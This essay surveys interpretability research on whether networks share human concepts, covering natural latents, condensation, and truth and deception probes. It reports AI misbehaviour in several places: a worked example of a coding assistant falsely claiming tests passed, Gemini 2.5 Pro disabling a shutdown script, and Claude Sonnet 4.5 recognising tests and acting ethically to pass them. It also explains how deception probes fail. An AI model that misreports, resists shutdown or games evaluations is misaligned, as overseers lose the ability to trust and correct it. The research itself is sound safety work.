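Networks that produce identical outputs can work very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so running it on every point produces the whole picture. Researchers can draw each neuron's activity as a picture in the same way.

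Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing ones they liked. The team trained the second by the usual method, gradient descent. The Picbreeder network's neurons mostly represented recognisable parts or regularities of the picture, while the second network's were disorganised. The team calls the second network's representation fractured, because it splits one concept into disconnected pieces that repeat the same computation, and entangled, because pieces that should be independent affect one another. For example, changing someone's hair colour in an entangled image generator might also change the leaves behind them.

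If language models are like this, a correct label could still mislead. A researcher might find a feature that a model uses for addition in calculus and label it "addition", without realising that a different part of the model does the addition in physics problems. If the researcher switched off that feature, the model could still do much of its addition.

Kumar and colleagues present the extension to large models as a hypothesis. Huh and colleagues' argument gives a reason to doubt it, because a network that only has to draw one picture can do so in many ways, while fewer solutions work for a language model that has to handle many different tasks. However, Kumar and colleagues expect the damage to be worst where training examples are sparse. That would be a problem for safety auditors, who often care about unusual situations.

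### Comparing networks with people

Colour provides some of the clearest evidence that networks and people share concepts. Earlier researchers had found that the distances between language models' representations of colours closely match how different those colours look to people. Huh and colleagues reproduced this result, then built another representation of colour from how often colours occur near each other in photographs. Both representations roughly matched a standard map of human colour perception.

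The language models may have learned this layout from text written by people who can see colours. That explanation works less well for the photographs, although cameras are designed to suit human vision.

Further evidence comes from work cited by Huh and colleagues, in which networks' measures of similarity between pictures agreed with people's judgments, even though nobody had trained the networks to imitate human perception.

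Other researchers have used network activations to predict brain activity, often successfully. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that Huh and colleagues mention such results only in passing, and derives a more direct test from their hypothesis. If a factor such as larger size moves networks towards an accurate representation of reality, and brains share that representation, then the same factor should make networks more similar to brains. However, Gröger and colleagues cite evidence that a formula with a great many adjustable weights can fit brain data well even if the network isn't particularly brain-like.

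Networks and people can also rely on different cues to recognise the same object, which makes it easy to mislabel a network's features. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested image classifiers on altered pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People usually went by the shape and answered "cat", while the classifiers tended to go by the texture and classify the picture as "elephant". Someone studying such a classifier with ordinary photographs, where cats have fur, could easily label a feature "cat" when "cat fur" would be more accurate. The difference may come partly from the design of these networks, which favours repeating patterns, and partly from their training on still pictures, since people learn from a moving world.

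These studies concern colours, objects and the appearance of pictures, and none tests whether a network's concept of harm or friendship matches a person's. Huh and colleagues note that many developers aim to build systems that resemble people, so some of the agreement may reflect the developers' choices.

### Words that depend on the speaker

Some concepts may have no compact description in the outside world for a network to discover. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection to Wentworth's idea that nouns pick out clusters of similar things. His example was "contamination", a word that carries the speaker's disapproval. Byrnes argues that the natural description of that disapproval is the output of a learning process that has run in the speaker's brain for a lifetime.

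The word "guest" refers to a person, but it also prompts the listener to understand the situation by analogy with earlier ones, in which somebody was a host and certain manners applied. Linguists call this background a frame. Someone could know every physical fact about a person in a hallway and still not know whether "guest", "burglar" or "plumber" was the right word. Word choice also depends on what the speaker is paying attention to. A bowl of soup is a dinner, a health food, a red object and something that is cooling down, and the speaker's interests determine which description comes to mind.

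Wentworth accepted Byrnes's examples to varying degrees and called an earlier list of them some of the most useful criticism he had received in four years of work on natural abstraction. He replied that a first version of his semantics would resemble a character who takes everything literally, but would still cover much of this. It would include ready-made references to the speaker and the listener. Part of the meaning of "contamination" could then be written as

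U(after) < U(before)

where U measures how well things are going by the speaker's standards. Wentworth also expected the theory to handle frames, because any decent account of "guest" has to say what else the word implies. He did not expect it to say much about what people pay attention to, except where this helps to choose between two senses of a word.

The inequality does not specify what U contains, and Wentworth said that nobody should direct an AI to pursue "human flourishing" based on such an account. A network could have a concept that matches "contamination" in every sentence it processes and still incorrectly predict what a particular person would object to.

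### Concepts made for communication

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, questioned why minds should share concepts at all. Suppose Alice and Bob see the same room from different angles, and each tries only to predict what they will see next. Each could keep a map of the room and track where they are standing, which would make their maps easy to compare. But each could also predict their own view without a map, using concepts that make sense only from where they stand.

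People form maps that others can use. Demski suggests that a major reason may be their need to talk to one another, which a system built only to predict its own inputs doesn't have. The natural-latent theorems don't remove the worry that such a system's concepts can't be shared, because they assume that both agents already predict the same observables. Wentworth said the point was new to him, but replied that unshareable concepts might be rare in practice and that researchers should understand the shareable ones first in any case.

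If Demski is right, language models are especially likely to share people's concepts, because they learn from text that people wrote to be understood. Their agreement with people would then be weaker evidence about the concepts of other systems, such as the predictor in the vault example, which learns from cameras.

### Concepts for which people have no word

Demski also worried about the opposite gap, where a network has concepts that people lack. If Alice wants to understand Bob, and a key step in his reasoning looks like gibberish to her, she should conclude that she has failed. A method that looks only for concepts people share would leave out that step, which might be the one that involves deception. One proposal in the same discussion was to count a translation as complete only if someone could use it to reproduce everything the network can do, including abilities that don't appear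 in tests. Wentworth put substantial probability on AIs using many alien concepts, and agreed that if they do, those concepts would be the hardest part of the problem.

People can often easily learn a concept they have no word for. People who have never seen snow may have no word for it, but Wentworth expects that they would recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they saw some. He thinks people will be able to learn most unfamiliar AI concepts in the same way, at least until AI systems use concepts too large to fit in a human brain.

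A few researchers have tried to teach people concepts found in networks. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in the chess program AlphaZero that did not seem to appear in human games, and found positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then did better on new positions of the same kind. The group was very small, and practice may explain some of the improvement, but the study suggests that experts can learn from a network without having a name for what they learn.

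In 2025 John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed inventing new words that people and models could share. To demonstrate this, they added words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent each new word. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made them more varied. In both cases people chose the concept and taught it to the model. Teaching people a word for one of the model's own concepts is harder, because they would have to learn from examples when the word applies, and a few examples usually fit more than one meaning.

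### Which version of the hypothesis fits

Readers of Wentworth's work have distinguished a strong version of the natural abstraction hypothesis from a weaker one. The strong version is that people and AIs will converge on one definitive set of abstractions. The weaker version is that only a limited range of abstractions is useful, so a wide enough search of an AI's concepts will probably find some that match people's.

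The evidence supports the weaker version, mainly for broad categories and for systems that learn from similar data. It counts against the strong version for current networks, because vision and language models organise details differently even when they handle those details consistently. Larger networks might still converge further, but stricter measurements show little sign of this so far.

Wentworth distinguishes human values from the things people value. He once put the chance that the natural abstraction hypothesis holds and that the things people care about are natural abstractions at about 70%, and later raised it to at least 85%. He is less certain that the values themselves are natural abstractions, partly because they differ so much between cultures. The concept of deception seems to involve both values and the things people value. Whether a speaker asserted something they believed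 to be false doesn't depend on anyone's values, but people disagree about whether a tactful silence deceives, and a network's concept of deception could match some people's and not others'.

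## Whether natural-latent theory has helped with real networks

Natural-latent theory offers a way to check whether a network and its users share a concept, and the check doesn't rely on anyone's impression of a few examples. It has two conditions, mediation and redundancy. But to apply them to a single direction in a language model, researchers must make several further decisions, few of which the theory settles.

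### Certifying one direction

Suppose a language model reads transcripts in which a coding assistant does two tasks for a user. Each task includes a test log and the assistant's report on the tests. Some versions of the assistant report failures honestly, while others claim that every test passed. A team has found a direction along which the dishonest versions seem to score high, and wants to certify it.

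The team first has to choose the observables. It might take the logs as X₁ and the reports as X₂. Misreporting is a mismatch between a log and a report, so neither reveals it alone. If passes and failures are equally likely in both, and the reports are unrelated to the logs, seeing only one leaves a full bit of uncertainty about whether they match. The team could instead take the whole first task as X₁ and the whole second task as X₂, so that each contains a log and a report. Any redundant variable is then a habit that shows up in both tasks, so a single lie in the first task doesn't qualify. The division into observables is an input to the theory, so the theory doesn't determine which division suits "deception".

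The team and the model must also assign the same probability to every possible pair of tasks. Nobody has such probabilities in their head, and small disagreements add up. Two predictors that differ by an average of 0.01 bits per word differ by 10 bits over a thousand words, while a yes-or-no variable can contain at most 1 bit. The team could reduce each task to a few questions, such as whether the log shows a failure and whether the report mentions it. People can estimate probabilities for the answers, but the team would then have built most of the concept into the observables by hand.

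Redundancy is easier to test. The team rounds the direction's score at the end of the first task to "high" or "low". The first task determines this value, because the model's activations at that point depend only on the text so far. The team then trains a classifier to predict the value from the second task alone, and measures its log loss, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. This loss can't be lower than the true uncertainty H(Λ | X₂), so it is an upper limit on the redundancy error. A classifier that is always 95% sure, and right 95% of the time, has a loss of 0.29 bits.

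Whether an error is small depends on how common the pattern is. If the score is high in half the transcripts, it contains 1 bit, and a classifier with a loss of 0.29 has recovered most of it. If the score is high in only 1% of transcripts, it contains 0.08 bits. The redundancy error then can't exceed 0.08 bits even if the second task provides no information about the score, and the bound in Theorem 1 is uninformative. Serious deception is presumably rare, so the team should compare each error with the information in the feature.

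A single direction will probably fail the mediation test. The team can estimate the error by comparing two predictors of the second task, one given the first task and one given only whether the score was high. If encoding the second task takes 1,500 bits with the first predictor and 1,900 with the other, the estimated mediation error is 400 bits. The true error could be higher or lower, because neither predictor is perfect. Most of the error probably has nothing to do with honesty, because the two tasks probably share a programming language, a user and a comment style, and one yes-or-no variable can't account for all of this.

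Theorem 1 is still of some use to the team, because it requires mediation only from the other agent's latent. If the direction is redundant, whatever a person uses to explain everything the two tasks have in common must determine the direction's score. That explanation would be a large bundle of facts, and the theorem doesn't single out misreporting. *The Plan − 2025 Update* mentions a partial remedy, splitting such a bundle into components that are natural over different parts of the system. For example, a component shared by every task for one user would probably describe the user.

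The last step is to name the result. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents still have the hard task of working out which words refer to which natural latents. One researcher has suggested using examples to do this, but only after showing that part of the network is a natural abstraction. A few examples might then be enough, because that part would have far fewer candidate meanings than an arbitrary neuron. This is probably the most practical use anyone has proposed for the theory in interpretability, though it depends on that part of the network passing the earlier tests.

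### Information in an unusable form

A network that only copies its input also satisfies the translation guarantee. Its activations determine every natural latent over the text, because the text does. The same is true of an untrained network if it gives different texts different activations. Such a network encodes misreporting only in the sense that its activations, like a stored copy of the transcripts, contain the information needed to identify it.

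The best reply is to require a small set of activations to meet both conditions. This excludes a copy of the first task, which nobody could reconstruct from the second, but it doesn't exclude every trivial case. If both tasks use the word "Python", an untrained network's feature for that word could be redundant across them. To show that a network has learned a latent and uses it, researchers still need to make comparisons with random networks and run interventions, as they do with other methods.

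The guarantee also doesn't cover the form in which a network stores information. In Othello, if you know whose turn it is, you can work out a disc's colour from whether it belongs to the current player, and vice versa. Under the theory, the two would count as the same latent, but linear probes could read only one of them from the network. Someone who wants to steer a model has to know which version the model stores and along what line or curve.

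Some natural latents may be impossible for a network to learn. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are rows of 100 random bits, and in a hidden set of 50 positions the number of 1s is either even in both rows or odd in both. Whether that number is even or odd is an exact natural latent, because either row is enough to determine it and the rows share no other information. Recognising the pattern from examples is a version of the subset parity problem. A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* cites this as a problem that gradient descent can't solve in practice, because it can't learn the solution one useful piece at a time.

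The reader argues that networks learn complicated solutions by assembling smaller ones that each improve their predictions a little. By a rough estimate that the reader hasn't checked in detail, learning a solution with 1,000 parts that are useless separately takes a number of training steps exponential in 1,000. If the largest piece that must be learned all at once has 50 parts, the number is exponential in 50 instead. So the statistics of an environment aren't enough to predict which latents a network will have. Wentworth agrees that the theory needs an account of learning, and suggests that singular learning theory, or something like it, is probably a necessary part. Singular learning theory studies how the shape of a network's error surface affects what it learns.

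### Too few latents, or too many

An exact natural latent requires each observable to fully determine the latent's value, and most evidence about people and AI systems is too noisy for that. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and a hesitant phrase indicates which with 80% accuracy. Someone who sees only that phrase still has 0.72 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the assistant is honest.

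Grouping observations helps, as it did with the coin flips. With 25 independent signs in each observable, the majority is wrong about once in 2,700 cases, and less than 0.01 bits of uncertainty remains. This is a good reply where evidence is plentiful, but it is weaker for deception, because a competent deceiver tries to leave few signs, and those that remain may all depend on the same cover story.

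There can also be too many natural latents. The two coding tasks share a programming language, an indentation style and perhaps the British spelling "colour". Any of these might come close to satisfying both conditions for some choice of observables, but an auditor needs very few of them. The auditor could start with a suspicious feature and test only that, but testing the conditions would not show whether the feature mattered to safety.

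One reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* complains that the theory puts very different things in one category, such as a particular rigid object and the general concept "tree". Another compares looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for one for a strong economy, and guesses that at least 10,000 people have contributed as much to our understanding of concepts. The first reader thinks that figure is much too high, but also doubts that natural latents are much progress. Wentworth and Lorell present natural latents only as a low-level tool, so their value depends largely on whether anyone can use them to build richer structures.

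### The critique of 2023

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, reviewed Wentworth's programme before he and Lorell developed natural latents. They separated the programme's main claims, wrote out formal proofs of several results and criticised its progress. Wentworth agreed with much of the criticism, and later work answered some of it.

| Criticism | Wentworth's reply in 2023 | What happened later |
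|---|---|---|
| The theorems concern infinite limits, but people use abstractions in finite systems | He agreed, and was working on it | Largely answered: the natural-latent theorems cover finite systems and approximate conditions |
| The definitions depend on the choice of variables | Physical locality strongly favours one way of dividing up the world | Made explicit, but not solved: the 2025 theorems assume that both agents share a division |
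| The results don't address how a mind encodes an abstraction | He agreed, and called this his main current work | Still on his list of open problems at the end of 2025 |
| Several key claims lack theoretical support | He agreed, and said he had once claimed too much | Partly answered: there is now a proof of when translation works, but not that useful summaries are small |
| There have been few experiments | He ran small ones for his own guidance and was still working out the details | He and Lorell tried to build an image editor, with little success |

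The critics did not fully accept the reply about locality. Physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which is reasonable even though the centre of mass mixes variables from distant places. A physicist in the discussion said that his field had met the same difficulty and had also turned to spatial locality. Locality helps less with text, where a pronoun may depend on a name several pages earlier.

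They also disagreed about whether interpretability needs the theory. The critics argued that researchers usually understand a network's inputs, so they can test what an activation means by working out how the network computes it. Wentworth replied that a network is already a circuit with known inputs, so if this were enough, there would be no interpretability problem. The approach had worked mainly for very small circuits, such as edge detectors. One of the critics agreed that it stops working as circuits grow, but disagreed with Wentworth about how researchers might extend it.

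### From handwritten digits to moving a head

In 2022, Wentworth ran early experiments on small networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In one, he calculated "local" natural abstractions in an image-generating network and reported that this worked quite well. He also wrote that theory was advancing faster than he had expected and practical application slightly slower. He called this a possible warning that the theory was losing touch with reality, but he wasn't yet worried.

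In late 2023 Wentworth and Lorell tried to put the theory into practice in one sprint, by building an image editor that would change natural latents inside a standard image-generating network. Others had built similar tools, but Wentworth and Lorell hoped natural latents would match human concepts better, so that a user could, for instance, move one person's head. At each stage they tried the easiest and crudest method, expecting that even a failure would teach them something useful. After three or four months the editor did not work very well, and they had learned little from it. Both came to see the project as a major mistake.

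Wentworth later said that the editor had succeeded about as well as the MNIST experiment. The editor had a higher standard to meet, because in the earlier work he had wanted only to move anything in the picture in some natural way. It is hard to tell whether the theory or the crude method was at fault. Still, in a trained image generator, the theory did not identify something as ordinary as a head reliably enough to edit it.

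The work used images because Wentworth thinks interpretability's focus on language models is a mistake. He wants to understand how a system gets from raw data to a high-level description of the world, and words are already such a description. A researcher who finds a relationship between the words "human" and "dog" still has to work out what it implies about humans and dogs. With an image generator trained on photographs, the researcher first has to understand the visual patterns that make up humans and dogs, but the relationship between them is closer to a fact about where dogs tend to be.

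Others in the discussion disagreed. One pointed out that a photograph is a messy grid of pixels, taken from one angle in one light, while text maps much more naturally onto concepts people understand. Another argued that interpretability researchers were still studying general laws of how networks learn, which should be much the same for images and text. Wentworth answered that the step from raw data to concepts is one of the main things researchers need to understand, and that studying text skips it.

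If X₁ and X₂ are the two halves of an encyclopedia article on perjury, either half shows that the topic is lying, but probably neither shows whether the writer lied. Certifying features as natural latents over text would therefore favour the topic of deception over the act, a confusion that already affects labels on sparse autoencoder features. Facts about the world can still leave traces in text. A hundred independent eyewitness reports of an earthquake have the earthquake in common. But if all hundred were based on the same mistaken news story, they would have only the story in common, and the mathematics could not distinguish the two cases.

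Wentworth and Lorell also spent several weeks of 2024 working on fluid simulation. In programs that simulate fluids at several scales, a person has to choose the summary quantities for each scale. If natural latents could provide these quantities automatically, the result would be a useful product and a clear test of the theory. By the end of the year the work had produced nothing notable, and they had started another project on an image generator.

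In 2025 their main focus moved away from natural latents. *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes two lines of work. One studies physical systems to find out which abstractions suit them, such as the few quantities that describe a gas. The other trains networks on data from the physical world and looks for general rules about how they store its patterns, ideally without knowing in advance what the patterns are. Wentworth says they understand the second much less well, although interpretability researchers would use it more directly.

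The update lists several gaps in the first line too. Natural latents may indicate which variables belong in a law, such as a gas's pressure and temperature, but not what the law is. They also don't provide a way to generate a realistic detailed state from a high-level description, as an image editor would presumably need to do. Wentworth also asks why people draw nearly all technical systems as boxes joined by lines, and whether every good high-level description takes this form. One reader suspects that it reflects the limits of human minds. For example, no diagram explains why methanol freezes at −98 °C rather than −96 °C. A computer simulation can produce the right number, but textbooks leave out the interactions behind it because they are too tangled for anyone to follow. If the reader is right, some structures may look natural to people partly because people can draw them.

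### A proof, its failure and a second proof

The theory has two versions of redundancy, and for over a year it was unclear whether they were compatible. The translation theorems need the stricter version, and Wentworth and Lorell call latents that meet it deterministic. Their earlier work used the weaker version, in which the second observable adds almost no information about the latent once the first is known. They call latents that meet this version stochastic.

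A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ means "there exists", illustrates the difference between stochastic and deterministic natural latents with a cold bathroom. The temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether a person gets goose pimples. In the example, there are four equally likely temperatures, and both happen only at the two lowest. Someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, so temperature is a stochastic natural latent. But it isn't deterministic, because the mirror leaves two temperatures possible, or 1 bit of uncertainty. A cruder variable, whether the temperature is one of the two lowest, is deterministic because it can be determined from either the mirror or the skin.

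The question was whether such a cruder variable always exists when the conditions hold only approximately. This matters in practice because stochastic latents are relatively easy to find in data, by looking for three variables that each make the other two independent. If a deterministic latent always exists nearby, finding three such variables means that a translatable latent exists too.

Wentworth and Lorell offered a prize for a proof in April 2025 and published their own that August, after the problem had held up much of their work for several months. They planned to largely abandon stochastic latents and rewrote their main paper around deterministic ones. Then the proof turned out to contain a mistake. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026) reports counterexamples in which one step of the proof introduces unlimited error. The translation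 theorems were unaffected, since they concern deterministic latents and have their own proofs. But it was again uncertain whether a theory restricted to deterministic latents left out cases that researchers would find in data.

The same post reports numerical evidence for the claim. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen also worked on it and noted one easy case. If a latent is a function of the two observables together, each redundancy error is at most the uncertainty about one observable given the other, so the errors are small when the observables nearly determine each other. A new proof appeared in August 2026.

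Even so, a deterministic latent can't always match a stochastic one exactly. A stochastic latent can use a coin toss to choose between two summaries, which a deterministic latent can't do. If one summary has a mediation error of 0 bits and a redundancy error of 2 bits, and the other has the reverse, the coin toss brings both errors to an average of 1 bit. A commenter on the new proof used this idea to show that one stronger version of the claim fails, but only if the deterministic latent has to mediate exactly as well as the stochastic one. Allowing any fixed amount of extra error removes the counterexample, and a practical test has to allow for some error anyway, so the exception matters little for interpretability.

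### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat has proposed a related theory, condensation, that deals with many latents at once. Demski, who introduces it in *Condensation* (2025), says its goals and methods resemble those of natural latents. Condensation stores information in packets, each marked with the observables it helps describe. A good arrangement lets someone reconstruct any group of observables by reading little more than the minimum number of bits.

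Suppose three messages are built from five independent coin tosses. Toss g affects all three messages, toss h affects only messages 1 and 2, and each message also has a toss of its own. Message 3 therefore contains 2 bits and the others contain 3 each. If each toss is stored in a separate packet, a reader who wants message 3 reads 2 bits, the minimum. If all five tosses are in one packet, the reader has to read 5. Eisenstat scores an arrangement on every possible group of messages, and the separate packets score perfectly on all of them.

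No single natural latent covers these three messages, because only g can be read from each of them, but messages 1 and 2 still share h once g is known. A researcher could find g and h together as a natural latent over messages 1 and 2, and g alone over messages 1 and 3, but would have to choose those pairs first. Condensation describes the whole arrangement, which is closer to what a language model needs if it has to track a topic, a speaker and a plan that affect different parts of a conversation.

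Eisenstat also proves an agreement theorem. If two people each have a perfect arrangement, either can work out any of the other's packets from their own packet for the same observables and their own packets for larger sets that include those observables. In the example, Alice might store h while Bob stores whether h and g match. Bob can't learn anything about h from his packet alone, but he can recover h by also reading g. The agreement between two natural latents is a special case with just one shared packet.

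Bob's packet is a valid part of his model, but someone who inspected it alone would find no correlation with Alice's concept. A researcher labeling a network's features might therefore have to read several of them together before any matched a human word.

The theory also distinguishes between models that make identical predictions. Researchers who compared it with natural latents considered 36 points on a plane, arranged in four clusters that formed two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones can assign the same probabilities as a model with variables for the clusters and groups. But reconstructing a late point in the first model requires reading every variable before it, so that model scores badly on most small sets of points. Language models predict text one word at a time, but this doesn't determine how they arrange information internally. A score of this kind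 could in principle be used to compare proposed decompositions of a network.

Condensation shares several limits with natural latents. A perfect arrangement requires every packet to be readable from each single observable it helps to describe, so noisy evidence causes the same trouble. The score counts the bits someone must read but not the work of decoding them, and someone still has to choose the observables. One simple worked example uses biased dice, each rolled several times, and a researcher developing the theory has said it needs better examples.

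## How much meaning safety work needs

No theory has yet established that a direction in a language model means deception. Developers still have to decide whether to release models, and some researchers think a roughly correct label for such a direction is good enough to help them decide. Others expect that methods nobody fully understands will stop working as models change.

### Two standards of success

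Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the company's interpretability team had, by late 2025, stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team was disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own. Most techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, such as agents reasoning at length and using tools.

The team now starts with a goal for future systems, such as detecting their deception. It then chooses a proxy task, a measurable problem on current models that should track progress towards that goal. One proposed task is to catch models lying in naturally occurring situations, such as when someone asks whether they faked a test. Researchers try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only when those fail. In one case, they investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it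 down, and they did not need to label any activations. The model's written reasoning suggested that it treated the shutdown as conflicting with an instruction to finish some maths problems. When the team told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Under this approach, the only justification a label needs is that it helps produce good results. The team recognises that a proxy task can mislead. For example, a lie detector that responds only to open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

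Around the same time, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argued for the opposite course in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which presents his personal view. He wants to fully understand how networks work. He compares current practice to debugging a program with print statements, each of which reveals a little and may mislead. A proper debugger, in contrast, exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. He also thinks people who know why a method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

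Gao would measure progress with two kinds of test. In the first, someone uses a feature's description to predict its scores, replaces the real scores in the network with those predictions, and checks that the network still performs as well. In the second, someone disables everything outside a proposed circuit and checks that the behaviour remains. Suppose the "deception" direction scores high both when the model lies and when it writes about a villain. Predictions from the label "the model is lying" would be wrong for every villain, so the network would probably write worse stories. A longer description that mentioned villains could pass the first test. Passing wouldn't establish whether the villains are errors, but researchers would have to tell an auditor about them in order to pass.

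Gao writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest such measures, but he points to progress on weaker ones. In 2022 researchers explained a simple language behaviour with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, or more than 1,500 channels. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't direct, because his team trained sparse networks for this purpose.

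One reader objected that no person can hold all of a large model's detail in mind. Even a confident answer to a single question requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network. The reader saw little reason to call the programme ambitious if it aims only to give better-supported answers. By contrast, a critic in the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that researchers who choose problems by their expected usefulness may miss the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how people would use their theories. Another participant replied that most progress comes from modest steps.

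### Truth probes

Truth probes have improved through better tests, without an agreed definition of truth or belief. In 2023 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes trained to separate true statements from false ones failed on negated statements. This could happen if a probe detects whether the words in a statement belong together. Such a probe would label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, because both pair Paris with France. It would get every plain statement right and every negated one wrong.

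Later researchers removed this shortcut by training on both kinds of statement. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a probe of this kind on answers Llama 3.3 70B gave as an ordinary assistant and as various personas, and it reached an AUROC of only 0.63. The probe had been trained on statements outside any conversation. When the team retrained it on the same statements, placed in replies to a user, its AUROC rose to 0.90.

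Even this version scored only 0.11 on the test that separates truth from obedience. The team's own probe scored perfectly, as expected, because its training data also included obedient falsehoods. The persona tests are stronger evidence because the training data contained no personas. The probe scored at least 0.90 on every persona test for all three models.

Of the four readings of the "deception" direction, this result most closely fits the one in which the model asserts what it treats as false. But in the harder persona test, the researchers inserted both the true and the false answers into the conversation. The probe therefore seems to detect text that is false by the ordinary assistant's standards, whether or not the model would have written it. The researchers tested only single exchanges, so the probe might fail over a long conversation in which the model drifts into another persona.

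### Probes for strategic deception

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect strategic deception. They trained one probe on true scientific facts combined with an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The facts were the same in both cases, so the probe had to learn from the effect of the instruction rather than from false statements. They trained another on role-play scenarios in which a character had a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

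The role-play probe scored highest of the eight earlier probes on the personas' ordinary answers, at 0.94. It still scored 0.82 when true and false answers both appeared under the persona's prompt. Another of von Klinski's tests helps show what it was tracking. In that test, the system prompt says that a character called Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13, but not that she will say so. If the probe tracked whether the character was lying, it would flag the answer 42, which Nora doesn't believe, and score near 0. If it tracked what the ordinary assistant treats as false, it would flag 13 and score near 1. It scored 0.64, so it may respond to a mixture of the two.

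*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether a similar probe depends on the lie or on the instruction to lie. Gemma 3 models answered factual questions after being told to answer either honestly or with deliberate falsehoods. The probes separated the two conditions with AUROCs of at least 0.998. However, the models gave the correct answer in 29% to 41% of the cases where they were told to answer falsely, so they may not have been lying in those cases. On the largest model, the probe's AUROC was 1.000 when the model had lied and 0.998 when it had answered correctly despite the instruction.

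A model might occasionally aim for a false answer and give the right one by mistake, but this probably explains few of the cases. More likely, the probe detected the prompt, which is closer to the topic of lying than to the act. A text-only classifier based on word frequencies did little better than chance, or worse, so the probe was at least not just detecting telltale words in the answers.

The probes also failed to detect other kinds of deception. On the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.46 on role-play deception. It scored 0.15 on answers that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs, an almost complete reversal. A probe trained on those contradictions scored 1.00 on similar examples but only 0.40 on instructed lies. Each probe may have learned a quirk of its dataset, or "deception" may cover several things that the model represents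 differently.

Kumar also concludes that the model doesn't encode deception along a single direction, because a probe limited to the dimension along which the activations varied most scored only 0.61 to 0.80. This result shows only that the probe used the wrong direction, since the full linear probe also reads a single direction and scored at least 0.998.

Changes of style caused failures that were easier to repair. When the models wrote like pirates, poets or robots, for instance, probes on the largest model did no better than chance. Kumar then added four of the eight styles to the training data, and the probe's average score on the other four rose to 0.98. Varied training data can thus make a signal more reliable without making its label correct, since the repaired probe might still be detecting the instruction to lie, whatever the style.

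An AUROC also doesn't indicate how many false alarms a monitor would produce. Suppose 100 of a million replies are deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of them while flagging 1% of the honest ones. It would correctly flag 95 replies and wrongly flag 9,999, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. The probe could still help a team that reviews every flag by hand, because they would read about 10,000 replies instead of a million, but a flag alone couldn't prove that a reply was deceptive.

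### Harmful intent on unfamiliar data

Google DeepMind changed direction after testing whether SAEs make better detectors. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise requests with harmful intent. They expected a probe built from a few SAE features to rely on the important concepts rather than accidental patterns, and so to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary linear probe.

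They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets. The test examples included kinds of jailbreaks that were not in the training data. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request so that a model will answer it. The test examples also included harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as one that asked the model only to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Probes that used a single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features fitted those examples but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar data than the linear probe did. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar data than probes trained on the original activations,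 so the SAE had probably discarded some relevant information.

The researchers could not tell whether the fault lay in the SAEs or in the idea that "harmful intent" is a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAEs did help them find a flaw in the data. One of the most predictive features responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison. Removing them may have made the linear probe look more robust.

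However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) could find such accidental patterns about as well with simple methods without an SAE. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, their summary, adds that SAE probes did not consistently beat simpler ones under difficult conditions.

These results favour the pragmatic approach, since a better-labelled set of features did not produce a better detector. They also show that a probe can distinguish a dangerous request from a harmless request to repeat dangerous text, even though both have the same topic. But people can label harmful intent by reading what the user wrote, whereas to label deception they would have to know what the model treats as false. The success with harmful intent therefore gives little reason to expect an equally good deception probe.

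### Steering a model away from suspicion

Anthropic has already used steering in at least one assessment before a model's release. When it ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for test recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%.

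The team derived the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did not beat it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the DeepMind team's new approach, Nanda (2025) uses the case to argue for simple methods and measurable tasks.

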